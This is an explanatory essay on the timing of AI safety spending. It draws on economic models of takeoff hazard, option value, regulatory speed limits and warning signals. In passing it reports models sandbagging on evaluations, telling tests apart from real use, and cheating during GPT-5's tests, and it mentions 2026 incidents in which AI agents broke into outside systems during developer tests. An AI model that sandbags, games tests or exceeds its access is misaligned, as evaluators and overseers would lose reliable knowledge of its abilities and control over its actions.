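In a July 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, Ord suggested that people specialise, with some preparing for transformative AI to arrive early and others for it to arrive late. He gave the example of a European alternative to American AI, which would be pointless if transformative AI were two years away but could be the most important project of all if it were ten years away. A foundation with a hundred grants can prepare equally well for both dates, which one person can't do.

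### A model of the final stage

In his essays, Ord says which kinds of work to do early, but he doesn't calculate how much the timing is worth. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, attempted that calculation in two papers from November 2026. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a "takeoff period" that begins when AI fully automates software engineering and ends when AI dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. "Early" in his papers therefore means early in this period, which lasts 18 months if nobody slows it down.

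A single AI company, or lab, has a stock of computing power (compute) that doubles every six months. It divides this among customers, capability research, which produces stronger models, and safety research. At full speed, customers get 45 per cent, capability research 50 per cent and safety research 5 per cent. The model then works as follows:

1. Capability, F, rises from 0 to 1. Quadrupling the compute for capability research doubles its speed, and stronger models speed it up further. The lab covers the second half of the range in the last three months.
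2. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S, that protects every later model. Half of the usual learning needs no compute of its own. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share, so if the lab moves all its compute into safety, it learns 2.74 times as fast.
3. Capability and knowledge together determine the hazard, the chance per month of an irreversible loss of human control, given that it has not happened yet:

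hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × speed of progress] × e^(−S)

4. Adding up the hazard over the whole period gives a total, H. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

The term h(F) is the hazard from running a model. The longer a model is in use, the more chances it has to act against its developers' intentions. The term k(F) is the hazard from advancing to a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. It depends on how far capability advances, not how long the advance takes. Knowledge reduces both hazards by the same proportion, halving them each time S rises by 0.69.

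Slowing down makes a lab safer only if safety research makes good use of the extra time, because a slower lab takes the same steps and spends more months running each model along the way. Gan tests a rule that cuts capability research to 7.7 per cent of compute and raises safety research to 25 per cent. If safety research produces no knowledge, this rule increases the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

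### How much research a strict limit needs

Gan asks whether a regulator could promise both a cap on risk and a limit on delay. The cap would keep the hazard for three companies together at or below 0.0492 a month, which is about a 4.8 per cent chance of catastrophe each month. The limit would ensure that no stage of capability arrives more than 12 months late, so that a rival country can't overtake.

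Without any safety knowledge, the hazard from merely running the final model would be 2.82 a month. That means roughly a three in four chance of catastrophe within a fortnight, and it is 57 times the ceiling. To find out whether the lab can learn enough in time, Gan calculates:

- A cut by a factor of 57 takes 5.84 halvings.
- If all compute goes to safety research, each halving takes 2.94 months, so the lab needs at least 17.2 months.
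- The lab has 30 months, 18 at full speed plus the 12 months of permitted delay.

On these figures, there is enough time. But if safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as Gan assumes (17.2 divided by 30), no policy can keep both promises. The real threshold is higher, because this calculation assumes the lab spends all its compute on safety, and such a lab would never develop the final model.

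A policy that does work is to spend all compute on safety research for 12 months, then restart development on its original timetable, a year late. By then the lab has four times as much compute, so capability research needs only 12.5 per cent of it to go at the original speed, and safety research gets the rest. This policy keeps both promises if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as Gan assumes. The risk of catastrophe is 8 per cent at that minimum and 2 per cent at the productivity he assumes, compared with 75 per cent at full speed in his main scenario.

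In exchange, customers receive nothing for 30 months and lose 13 per cent of the value of five years of services. If the regulator could be sure that research was as productive as Gan assumes, 7.5 months of learning would be enough, and customers would lose 4.1 per cent, with a catastrophe risk of 8 per cent.

The fall from 75 to 8 per cent doesn't show how much early research is worth, because the safer lab also does far more research. To isolate the effect of timing, both schedules have to cost the same.

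### The same budget, spent earlier

Gan (2026) makes that comparison in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. Under every schedule below except full speed, customers give up 11.5 per cent of the value of the services they would have received during the takeoff period, or about 2.1 months' worth. Capability research keeps its 50 per cent share, so nothing is delayed.

| Schedule | Safety share of compute | Probability of catastrophe |
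|---|---|---:|
| Full speed | 5% throughout | 75.0% |
| Constant share | 14.8% throughout | 57.7% |
| Two stages | 25.8%, then 5% | 52.1% |
| Twelve stages | Over a third at first, falling to 5% | 51.0% |

Early-weighted spending therefore reduces the risk to 51 per cent, compared with 58 per cent for a constant share. A single well-timed switch, about 12 months into the model's 18-month timetable, achieves most of this improvement. The twelve-stage schedule keeps the safety share above 5 per cent until about month 15. The lab has to do its extra research before the final rush, when three-quarters of the danger arises, but it does not have to do it all in the first few weeks.

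Customers lose less when a lab moves a given share of its compute to safety early, because the lab has less compute and weaker models at that stage. Early research is also more useful, because nearly all the hazard is still to come. This advantage doesn't depend on how high the original risk is. In the main scenario, early-weighted spending removes about half of the total hazard, while a constant share removes 38 per cent. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed were 25 per cent, early-weighted spending would reduce it to 14 per cent, again removing about half of the total hazard.

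Three of Gan's assumptions favour early spending. The first is that a given amount of services has the same value whenever customers receive it, apart from a small discount for delay. The second is that the danger ends when the takeoff period does. The third is that learning depends on the share of compute that goes to safety, not on the amount. By month 18 the lab has eight times as much compute as it started with, but it learns no more from a 5 per cent share than it did at the start. If the amount mattered too, the growth of compute could stop being a reason to start early. Gan notes that some models of economic growth support the opposite conclusion, that people should move resources towards safety as they become richer, because extra consumption matters less to them.

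### When waiting wins

In the simplest version of the first paper, the value of pausing development for a month is the knowledge gained in that month times the hazard still to come, minus the hazard of running the current model during the pause. At the start this is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002 = 0.117, so a month's pause removes about 8 per cent of the total hazard. The value then falls, and from month 15.9 a pause does more harm than good, because by then the current model is dangerous to run and little hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce.

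This version assumes that research is always equally productive and that its results never lose their value. Gan relaxes both assumptions. Stronger models might make safety research more productive, for instance by doing some of it. And findings about weak models might not apply to stronger ones, which is close to what Ord meant by nearsightedness. Waiting is better only if the extra protection from later research exceeds the protection lost in the meantime plus any increase in the hazard during the pause.

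The next table gives the best time to start a 12-month pause in which capability research stops and its compute goes to safety. Without a pause, the probability of catastrophe is 75 per cent.

| Productivity of research by the end | Early knowledge that survives to the end | Best month to start | Fall in risk if the pause starts at once | Fall in risk at the best start |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
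| Unchanged | 100% | 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Three times as high | 100% | 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Unchanged | 50% | 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| Three times as high | 50% | 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

Waiting brings a worthwhile gain only when research becomes more productive and early knowledge also loses value. Under Gan's formulas, a month of research at month 9.2 produces about 22 per cent more knowledge than a month at the start, and 57 per cent of that knowledge survives to the end instead of 50 per cent. The later month is therefore about 39 per cent more useful against the final model. The lab loses little by waiting, because the early models are not very dangerous.

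In that case, an immediate start still achieves 44.8 of the possible 47.9 points, so choosing the wrong month loses about 3 points. Losing early knowledge reduces the benefit of an immediate pause by about 15 points and puts the two promises to the regulator at risk. If half of the knowledge is lost, a year of research at the start is enough to keep both promises only if research is more productive than Gan assumes.

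Gan doesn't test a loss as large as the one Ord had in mind. If less than a tenth of early research kept its value, the case for waiting would be much stronger. But the two losses aren't directly comparable, since Ord was thinking of decades and also counted work that others would have done anyway. Money spent before AI can automate software engineering falls between the two cases, because it funds research on weaker systems than any in Gan's model, but much closer to the danger than in 2014.

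### Where Gan's numbers come from

The numbers behind these results are assumptions and estimates. Most of the important ones come from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote *AI 2027*. It gives the length of the takeoff period and the 75 per cent risk "for the sake of example", and says its authors are highly uncertain about both the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of making AI safe. The 12-month limit on delay comes from its estimate that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped. Gan chose the ceiling so that a lab following it would use up exactly that year. The shares of compute are his own assumptions, which he compares with company accounts.

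The rest of the model depends on how much a month of safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe, which nobody has measured. Gan estimates this from another of the project's illustrative figures. The project suggests that the risk might fall from 75 to about 40 per cent if independent assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it. Gan treats this drop as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff period. For the pause to have that effect, each month of research at the usual 5 per cent share must remove 8.3 per cent of all later hazard.

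This step is hard to justify because the AI Futures Project thinks slowing down is most valuable late in the takeoff period, when going too fast is most dangerous and AI systems are capable enough to help with safety research. It prefers risk assessments to fixed shares of compute partly because fixed shares add most of the extra time too early. If the fall to 40 per cent depends on slowing down late, it is not evidence of what early research can do. Gan says his reading is a modelling assumption, and he tests both lower and higher productivity. He also compares fixed rules by minimax regret, which measures how far each could fall short of the best choice. People with different figures can still use the formulas, but the percentages follow only from the project's opinions and Gan's reading of them.

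### The case for a late pause

Bostrom (2026) reaches a different answer in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He considers only the interests of people alive today, about 170,000 of whom die every day. If superintelligence could cure ageing, each year of delay would deprive many of them of a much longer life. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without it and 1,400 if it succeeds, so launching it immediately would increase life expectancy as long as the chance of it killing everyone was below 97 per cent.

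Even so, he often finds that a delay is worthwhile. People with an average of 40 years left to live have about a 2.5 per cent chance of dying each year, so another year of safety work is roughly worth the wait if it increases the chance of a successful launch by more than 2.5 per cent, for example from 80 to 83 per cent. The best delay is longest when safety research progresses at a moderate pace. Very fast progress shortens it because the risk soon becomes low, and very slow progress usually shortens it because waiting achieves little.

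Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once researchers can study the final system. Until then, they have to work with weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. After the final system exists, he assumes a few weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fast progress, then several years at roughly the rate before the system existed, and very slow progress after that. Under many of his settings, the best policy is to build the system quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before using it widely, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Sometimes it is even worth speeding up development to reach the period of rapid progress sooner.

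Bostrom's model assumes the productive period, which is an extreme form of the condition under which waiting is the better choice in Gan's model, where stronger systems make research more productive. The two also disagree about the danger of a finished but unreleased system. Gan treats running it as very dangerous in itself, so a pause at the end adds to the risk. In Bostrom's model, the catastrophe happens at launch, and the main harm of a pause is that people go on dying of other causes. His plan therefore requires that researchers can contain the system while they study it. If they can't, most of the protection has to be ready before the system exists.

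Bostrom also warns that a pause that comes too early could look pointless and make people less willing to accept another one when it matters. Unused compute could build up in the meantime and lead to a sudden, more dangerous jump when the pause ends. Gan's policy of learning first has this risk, because the lab restarts with four times as much compute and the plan works only if the lab doesn't use the extra compute to go faster.

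Bostrom's argument weakens the case for early research on specific methods, but it strengthens the case for early spending on people and equipment. The most productive period for safety work may last only weeks or months, much less time than it takes to train researchers or set up secure places to test the system. Ord thought nearsightedness affected these general-purpose resources least.

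## The option-value argument: keeping later choices open

A funder who trains researchers and buys equipment now, but chooses projects later, is paying to keep that choice open. Economists use the term "option value" for what a decision maker gains from being able to decide later, once more is known. The theory can support either waiting or acting early, depending on which keeps more alternatives open.

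### Deciding before or after the news

Option value entered environmental economics through decisions about land. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied whether to develop or preserve a natural area when development is permanent and nobody yet knows what either use will be worth. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher 1997) sets out the basic calculation in two periods. At the start of the second period, the owner learns the true values and can still develop preserved land, but cannot undo earlier development.

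Suppose, with invented numbers, that preserved land will be worth 50 in the second period, while developed land will be worth either 100 or 20, with equal chances. Developed land is worth 60 on average, so an analyst who compares averages would choose to develop. An owner who waits to learn the value of developed land will develop if it is 100 and preserve if it is 20, and so expects the average of 100 and 50, which is 75. The option value is the difference between 75 and 60, which is 15. The owner should develop at once only if having the development one period earlier is worth more than 15.

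In symbols, let B(0) and B(1) be the second-period values of preserved and developed land, and let E stand for the average over everything the owner might learn:

option value = E[max{B(0), B(1)}] − max{E[B(0)], E[B(1)]}

This option value can never be negative, because someone who waits can always ignore the news. It is zero if the news would not change the decision. If developed land would be worth either 100 or 60, the owner would develop in both cases and gain nothing from learning which.

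*Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) examines a similar problem, a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain values with their averages choose the irreversible option too often, even if they are not averse to risk.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty* applies the same reasoning to companies. Pindyck's *Lectures on Real Options* (2008) gives the example of a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year. The price of a widget is $100 now, but next year it will move to $150 or $50, with equal probability, and stay there. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, building the factory now brings an expected profit of $300. If the firm waits a year and builds only if the price has risen, the expected profit is $386 in today's money, even though the firm gives up a year's sales.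 A positive expected profit is therefore not enough to justify investing now. McDonald and Siegel found that, under quite ordinary assumptions, it can be best to wait until the benefits are twice the cost.

Fisher shows that the land and factory calculations are formally equivalent. Postponing a decision is valuable only if the decision maker learns something in the meantime and can still act on it. The practical rule is to go ahead when the cost of delay exceeds the expected value of the information that delay would bring. Bernanke (1980) states this rule for business investment in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*.

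### Lost money and lasting damage

A safety funder can't recover the salaries and computing time spent on a research programme, which is a reason to wait. But a catastrophe can't be reversed either, and expertise takes time to build. A funder who waits therefore keeps the money but loses the chance to buy some of what it could have paid for earlier.

Climate economists have studied this conflict for decades. In *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, Kolstad (1996) writes that society might emit less today in case the environmental damage proves permanent, or invest less in pollution control in case the equipment proves unnecessary. According to Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, Kolstad found in an earlier model that faster learning would be a reason to cut emissions more now if society could always recover the cost of cutting them.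 If some of that cost can't be recovered, uncertainty can push the decision either way.

Pindyck (2001) gives a numerical example in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*. A policy costing $2 billion would permanently end the emission of 300,000 tons of a pollutant a year. The pollutant does $20 of damage per ton each year it remains in the environment, and 2 per cent of it disappears naturally each year. In ten years the damage will change to either $10 or $30 per ton, with equal probability, and society will then know which. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis favours acting now, because the benefits are worth $2.5 billion.

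The comparison changes if society can also choose to wait ten years. There is then an even chance that it never spends the $2 billion, and otherwise it spends the money later, so the expected saving is $1.330 billion in today's money. But waiting allows ten more years of pollution, which does $0.824 billion of damage. It also adds $0.419 billion in expected damage from the case where the harm turns out to be low and society decides to live with it. The damage totals $1.243 billion, slightly less than the saving, so waiting is better.

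The next table shows what happens when Pindyck changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Saving from waiting ($bn) | Extra damage from waiting ($bn) | Better choice |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Original case | 1.330 | 1.243 | Wait |
| Pollutant disappears at 1% a year | 1.330 | 1.492 | Act now |
| Future damage of $0 or $40 per ton | 1.330 | 0.824 | Wait |
| 90% of the cost is recoverable | 0.726 | 0.824 | Act now |

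More lasting damage favours acting now, and so does a policy whose cost society can mostly recover if it turns out to be unnecessary. A wider range of possible damage favours waiting, even though it makes the worst outcome worse. This is because, if the damage turns out to be high, the policy is in force from year ten onwards whether society acted at once or waited. The choices differ after that date only if the damage turns out to be low, in which case society would have wasted the money by acting early. Pindyck calls this a "good news principle".

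His 1998 paper models a society that can act at any time while the damage from pollution drifts up and down. If the damage were certain to stay the same, the policy would be worthwhile once damage reached $16 per ton. With fluctuations of about 20 per cent a year, society should wait until the damage reaches $32, and with fluctuations of 40 per cent, until it reaches almost $60. More uncertainty always means more delay in this model. A short delay adds only a little pollution, whereas adopting the policy commits society to its whole cost.

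This reasoning depends on society still being able to act after it gets bad news. It usually can when pollution builds up over decades, but if an AI catastrophe gives no warning, society gets the bad news only when the catastrophe happens. Waiting to fund safety work would then do far more harm than a few extra years of pollution, so the worst outcomes do affect when a funder should act. Greater uncertainty about such a danger is not in itself a reason to delay.

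The possibility of catastrophe also changes the climate results. Sims, in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty*, notes that the unrecoverable costs of environmental policy often have a larger effect than irreversible environmental damage. Narain and Fisher (1999), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Global Warming*, found nearly the opposite in a model where greenhouse gases raise the chance of a catastrophe that permanently reduces human welfare to zero. The build-up of lasting gases affected the best rate of emissions more than the loss of investment did. However, their model leaves out option value because nobody in it can use new information to change course. Early action is worthwhile in the model because it makes the catastrophe less likely, which is the expected-value argument.

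How much of a safety budget can be recovered depends on what it buys. Researchers can move to other subjects and computers can run other work, but a finished study of a danger that never arrives has little other use. Ending a grant is also easier than repealing a law. Pindyck points out that adopting an environmental policy, or changing an existing one, is very difficult politically. This is another reason early regulation is harder to justify than early research.

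### The option in the three-policy example

At the original probabilities of 90, 8 and 2 per cent, the pilot beats waiting by 4.8 to 5.2, but only because it can be expanded.

Suppose it couldn't, perhaps because nobody had set aside the money or there was no one left to hire. Harm of 60 would then remain in both dangerous states. Adding the pilot's cost of 2 gives a loss of 62 in each, and an expected loss of

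0.90 × 2 + 0.08 × 62 + 0.02 × 62 = 8.0

This is worse than waiting. Being able to expand after a warning reduces the loss from a late danger from 62 to 22. The chance of needing that saving of 40 is 8 per cent, so the option is worth 3.2 and lowers the expected loss to 4.8.

The figure of 62 for the fixed pilot is pessimistic because it assumes that a funder who started one can do nothing more after a warning, whereas a funder who waited can still mount a rushed response. If the funder with the fixed pilot could mount the same response, and the pilot did nothing to improve it, the loss from a late danger would be 42 and the expected loss 6.4. The option to expand would then be worth 1.6, and a pilot that could not expand would still be worse than waiting.

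Waiting also has option value, because it too relies on a response to the warning. Without that response, waiting would lose 100 in both dangerous states, for an expected loss of 10. If dangers never gave a warning, even a fixed pilot would beat waiting, with an expected loss of 8.0 instead of 10, because it prevents some harm directly. The value of being able to expand depends on whether a warning would come in time to act on it.

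The full programme's high cost would matter less if the funder could put the resources to equally good use elsewhere once it was clear that no danger was coming. Using Pindyck's idea of a recoverable cost, we find that the full programme would beat the pilot only if the funder could recover more than about 92 per cent of what each programme had cost. Few safety programmes are likely to come close to that.

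### Waiting and paying to learn

A decision maker can keep a choice open by doing nothing, or can pay to be better prepared for it. Tewari, who works at an investment firm specialising in AI, compares these options in *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models companies deciding when to adopt AI. A company that waits can see how the technology develops but gains no skill in using it. A company that runs a pilot pays for that skill and can still decide later whether to adopt the technology fully. The pilot is better than waiting exactly when the expected value of the skill exceeds the pilot's cost. Uncertainty alone does not justify a pilot, and a polished demonstration that leaves no lasting skill is worth very little.

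A safety funder who waits can read other people's test results and incident reports for free, but reading them doesn't provide a team that can run the tests or a manager who knows whom to hire when the budget grows tenfold. In the three-policy example, the pilot's expected benefit is 2.4, with 1.6 from a better response to a late danger and 0.8 from protection against an early one. Neither benefit alone would cover the pilot's cost of 2.

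Since two-thirds of the benefit comes from the later response, the pilot should focus on work that will still be useful then. Tests that researchers can adapt to new models are more likely to stay useful than a detailed study of one current model. Ord's advice to begin with skills and growth follows similar reasoning, although he was considering how best to use people's time.

### A speed limit that responds to news

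In the models so far, information arrives as time passes, whatever anyone does, but people also learn about a technology by building and using it. In *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), the MIT economists Koh and Sanguanmoo study both ways of learning together. In learning by doing, a company develops or deploys a technology further and sees what happens. In learning by waiting, the technology stays at the same level while people learn more about it. Learning by doing may take a dangerous technology to a level that nobody can reverse, but learning by waiting delays the benefits of a safe one. Bostrom's plan to finish a superintelligent system and then pause before using it widely combines the two.

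Their model has a regulator, who acts for society, and one company:

1. The technology is either good or bad, and nobody knows which. The higher its level, the more society gains if it is good and the more society loses if it is bad.
2. In each period the company chooses a level, which can never be lower than the one before.
3. The company knows everything the regulator knows and may know more.
4. The company is more willing than society to take risks, because it gets a larger share of the gains or bears a smaller share of the harm.
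5. The regulator can tax, subsidise or forbid any path of development. It doesn't know what the company will learn or exactly how its interests differ from society's, so it looks for the policy with the best worst-case result.

The best policy is a simple cap on how far the company may take the technology in each period. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it controlled development itself and had only its own information. The company pays nothing for staying at or below the cap. As the regulator learns more, it may raise the cap faster, raise it more slowly or hold it where it is.

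Suppose, for example, that the next step in development would gain society 10 if the technology is good and lose it 10 if the technology is bad. Society should take the step if the probability that the technology is good is above 50 per cent. A company that gains the same 10 but bears only half the loss will take the step at any probability above 33 per cent.

If the regulator puts the probability at 45 per cent, the cap prevents a step that the company would otherwise have taken. If the regulator puts it at 60 per cent, the cap allows the step. If a private test then lowers the company's estimate to 30 per cent, the company holds back, and society is better off than if the regulator had been in charge, because the regulator would have gone ahead. If the test lowers the estimate only to 40 per cent, the company goes ahead when society would be better off stopping, but the regulator, without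 the test result, would have made the same mistake.

So the company either does what the regulator would have done or holds back for a reason that is even stronger for society. The proof also covers companies that hold back because they expect to learn something later. No other policy can guarantee more, because the company might have no private information, in which case the regulator can't do better than its own plan.

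A tax on development gives less protection than a hard limit. In an earlier model, where people learn only through development, Koh and Sanguanmoo's *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) identifies a danger called weak optimism, in which the company remains just confident enough to continue, although society would prefer to stop if it held the same belief. This can easily happen when harm is rare but extreme, because each period without a disaster makes the technology look safer. If the tax rises in proportion to development, there is no limit to how badly society can do in the worst case, which a hard limit on development prevents.

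If the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the adjustable cap is also the only policy with the same guarantee that a regulator would never have reason to replace later, whatever had happened. With other policies, a company could change its behaviour in the hope of influencing the next set of rules.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The worst case in this model covers what the company might know and want, but not disagreement about how dangerous the technology is. The regulator and the company start with the same probability that the technology is bad, and the regulator knows what society would gain or lose at each level. Koh and Sanguanmoo therefore address only part of the deep uncertainty around AI. Two officials who start from different probabilities would set different caps, and the theorem doesn't show which is right.

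The model also includes only one company and a regulator that can enforce the cap perfectly. With several companies or countries, one might exceed the cap while the others waited, which would remove some of the benefit of waiting. Gan tries to account for this by limiting delay to 12 months. The guarantee also holds only if the company is less cautious than society. A company that feared lawsuits more than society feared the harm might hold back a beneficial technology, and a cap can't make the company go faster.

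Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how anyone would enforce them. With hindsight, they consider the 2023 open letter calling for a pause premature, and they do not argue that AI needed a speed limit from the beginning.

An extension of the model includes safety research by letting a bad technology become a good one as people find ways to reduce its harms. This may be harder at higher levels of the technology. Waiting has an additional benefit in this extension, and a cap that accounts for that benefit still gives the best guarantee. But the rate of improvement depends only on time and the level of the technology, so we can't use the model to determine how much to spend on safety or how much a larger budget would achieve.

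The case for spending comes mainly from the regulator's need for information, since the regulator can adjust the cap only in response to what it knows. If nobody in government can run tests or interpret a company's results, officials may have to leave the cap close to their first guess, even when better information would justify stopping or going faster. More information can't weaken the guarantee, because the regulator is free to ignore it. Like the pilot in the example, hiring and training people with these skills before they are needed is a small cost now that makes a better decision possible later.

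## Whether a warning would come in time

So far, the three-policy example has assumed that a late danger always gives a warning and that the funder always acts on it in time. This requires a usable signal that people believe and that arrives early enough for them to finish preparing.

If each condition has an 80 per cent chance of holding when the earlier ones hold (again an invented figure), the warning works 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51 per cent of the time. If a late danger without a working warning does as much harm as an early one, the expected loss from waiting rises from 5.2 to 7.5. The pilot's expected loss rises less, from 4.8 to 6.4, because the pilot gives some protection even when nobody has time to expand it. The full programme is still the worst choice, at 12.2. Doubts about the warning strengthen the case for starting small, but in this example they never justify funding everything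 now.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why clear warnings tend to come late. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but can't foresee what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, industries and daily habits depend on the technology, so changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples is an early British royal commission on the motor car, which considered dust from untarred roads the most serious problem. Its members could still have shaped how the country used cars, but they could not have foreseen the effects of mass ownership.

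Collingridge did not expect better forecasts to solve this problem. He advised decision makers to prefer choices whose mistakes they can discover quickly and correct cheaply. A small safety programme that a funder can expand or close fits that advice.

Bengio and colleagues describe a closely related problem, the evidence dilemma. They warn that policies, like the technology in Collingridge's account, can become hard to change, because acting too early may mean "entrenching ineffective interventions". They think the dilemma is most acute where scientific understanding is most limited, which is also where a funder would most like to wait for evidence.

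Parts of AI are already hard to change. A small number of models support services in healthcare, finance and education, and fixing a model after deployment disrupts the work that depends on it. Developers can't recall an open-weight model, because anyone can download and keep its trained parameters.

### The case for resilience

If warnings are this unreliable, a society could prepare to recover from harm instead of trying to predict it. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made this case in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He contrasted anticipation (predicting and preventing dangers) with resilience (coping with them once they appear). He argued that money spent on preventing one danger is wasted if a different one arrives, whereas wealth, knowledge and spare capacity help against almost any danger. He also thought that people learn which dangers are real largely by trial and error, so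 forbidding every trial that might go wrong would leave them less safe. He still favoured anticipation where people can predict a danger and know how to prevent it.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because organisations adopt new tools slowly even when the tools improve quickly. If they are right, society will have time to notice failures and respond. They want governments to make reducing uncertainty a main policy goal and to rely on resilience against catastrophic risks. They argue that drastic measures designed for uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology.

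Narayanan and Kapoor's position still requires spending before a disaster. The Austin ML Journal Club's summary of *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) lists four kinds of resilience: protection for democratic institutions, the technical and policy skills that defences depend on, measures that help however AI develops, and measures that assume humans stay in control. In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Narayanan and Kapoor urge policymakers to invest heavily in resilience because they expect that governments will otherwise be forced into more onerous and less effective measures. Skills and institutions take years to build, so their position also supports early spending, but on defences that work against many dangers.

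The main objection is that people can learn from a failure only if they survive it and can still correct it, which an irreversible loss of control would not allow. Narayanan and Kapoor's best reply is that the alternative, nonproliferation, is fragile. Keeping powerful AI out of most people's hands "relies on a single chokepoint", while resilience spreads defences across society.

This reply is convincing for cyberattacks, which thousands of organisations can defend against separately. It is weaker when the harm begins inside an AI company, where slow adoption by customers gives no protection. In the 2026 incidents, AI agents broke into outside systems during their developers' own tests.

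### Whether a signal arrives

The most useful warning would be a test that reveals a dangerous ability before anyone has used it. Bengio and colleagues find that current tests can overstate or understate what a model can do. Multiple-choice questions can make a model look more capable than it is, because it can reach the right answer by a shortcut. But in some experiments models have performed worse under evaluation than elsewhere, which is called "sandbagging". Models also now distinguish tests from real use more often, so a dangerous ability could go undetected until after release.

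Evaluators can check for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on tests. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, used AI to review the reasoning that OpenAI's GPT-5 produced during its tests. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says the review helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be sandbagging. The review also caught many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to a checklist of questions made METR more confident that the results were not misleading. These checks depend on the developer's cooperation, and METR expects extending them to more capable models to take considerable work.

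A test also stops giving useful warnings once models can do nearly everything in it. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is the task length at which a model would succeed half the time. METR sets the length of each task by timing human experts on it, and the tasks are mostly in software. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that the time horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, and that a model may finish them much faster than a person would.

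By January 2026, METR's task set contained relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do, according to its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). In May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR has since added longer tasks, but for several months its measure was least precise for the most capable models.

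Even an accurate result may reach outsiders late. METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model, and it does not test every model. Bengio and colleagues point out that leading companies also have internal models more capable than the ones they release. A funder who watches only public results therefore learns about a new ability after the developer does.

### Whether people believe it

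In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that AI would produce many warning signs, but that none would persuade everyone that the danger was close. He drew on an experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Of the students who sat alone, 75 per cent reported the smoke, compared with 10 per cent of those who sat with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky concluded that the main use of a fire alarm is to let people know that everyone else has heard it too, so that nobody feels foolish for leaving.

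He also doubted that the people building a technology would know how close it was. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that human flight was fifty years away, and the brothers flew two years later.

The best reply is that people can agree in advance which test result should lead to which action. Developers have attempted this with if-then commitments, in which they promise certain safeguards once a model reaches a stated ability. Developers have also acted on ambiguous evidence. In 2025, for example, several added safeguards against biological weapons. But they could still release their models with those safeguards in place. They would lose far more by heeding a warning that required them to stop, so they would be harder to convince.

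Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell explain how such people can exploit doubt in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). They agree that policy needs evidence but argue that a very high standard of proof leads governments to neglect dangers that are new or hard to measure. Companies also control much of the evidence and can choose what to disclose. In the debates over tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s, calls for more evidence helped industry delay regulation.

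Those who prefer to wait can answer that people rejected good evidence about tobacco, which doesn't show that governments should act without any. They can add that a demand for evidence may be reasonable even if companies have abused similar demands. Casper and his co-authors accept part of this, since they want the first AI regulations to produce evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to reduce uncertainty, so both sides support paying for better measurement now. They disagree about how much else to do before the results come in.

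METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up research at the company. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it might help other developers. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Researchers at both organisations were unsure how to weigh it, and outsiders have even less information.

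Specialists can also misjudge a signal they can see in full. In January 2026, Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest time horizon at the end of the year. In March, after the result for Claude Opus 4.6, she wrote that her software forecasts already seemed much too conservative. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November, public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks. The two task sets are not directly comparable, but her original forecast no longer looks far off.

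### Whether it leaves enough time

Kinniment and colleagues estimate that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. If the trend continued over two years of preparation, they would double about 6.7 times, or grow about a hundredfold. A time horizon of 27 hours would become about 2,700 hours, more than a year of full-time work for one person.

A funder who waits for a signal therefore has to act on one well before the danger. If preparation takes L months and the horizon doubles every d months, the funder has to start when the horizon is no more than the dangerous level divided by 2^(L/d). Suppose, for illustration, that a danger appears at a horizon of 2,000 hours, about one working year. The table shows when a two-year preparation would have to start.

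| Doubling time | Growth in two years | Latest horizon at which to start | Time from 27 to 2,000 hours |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
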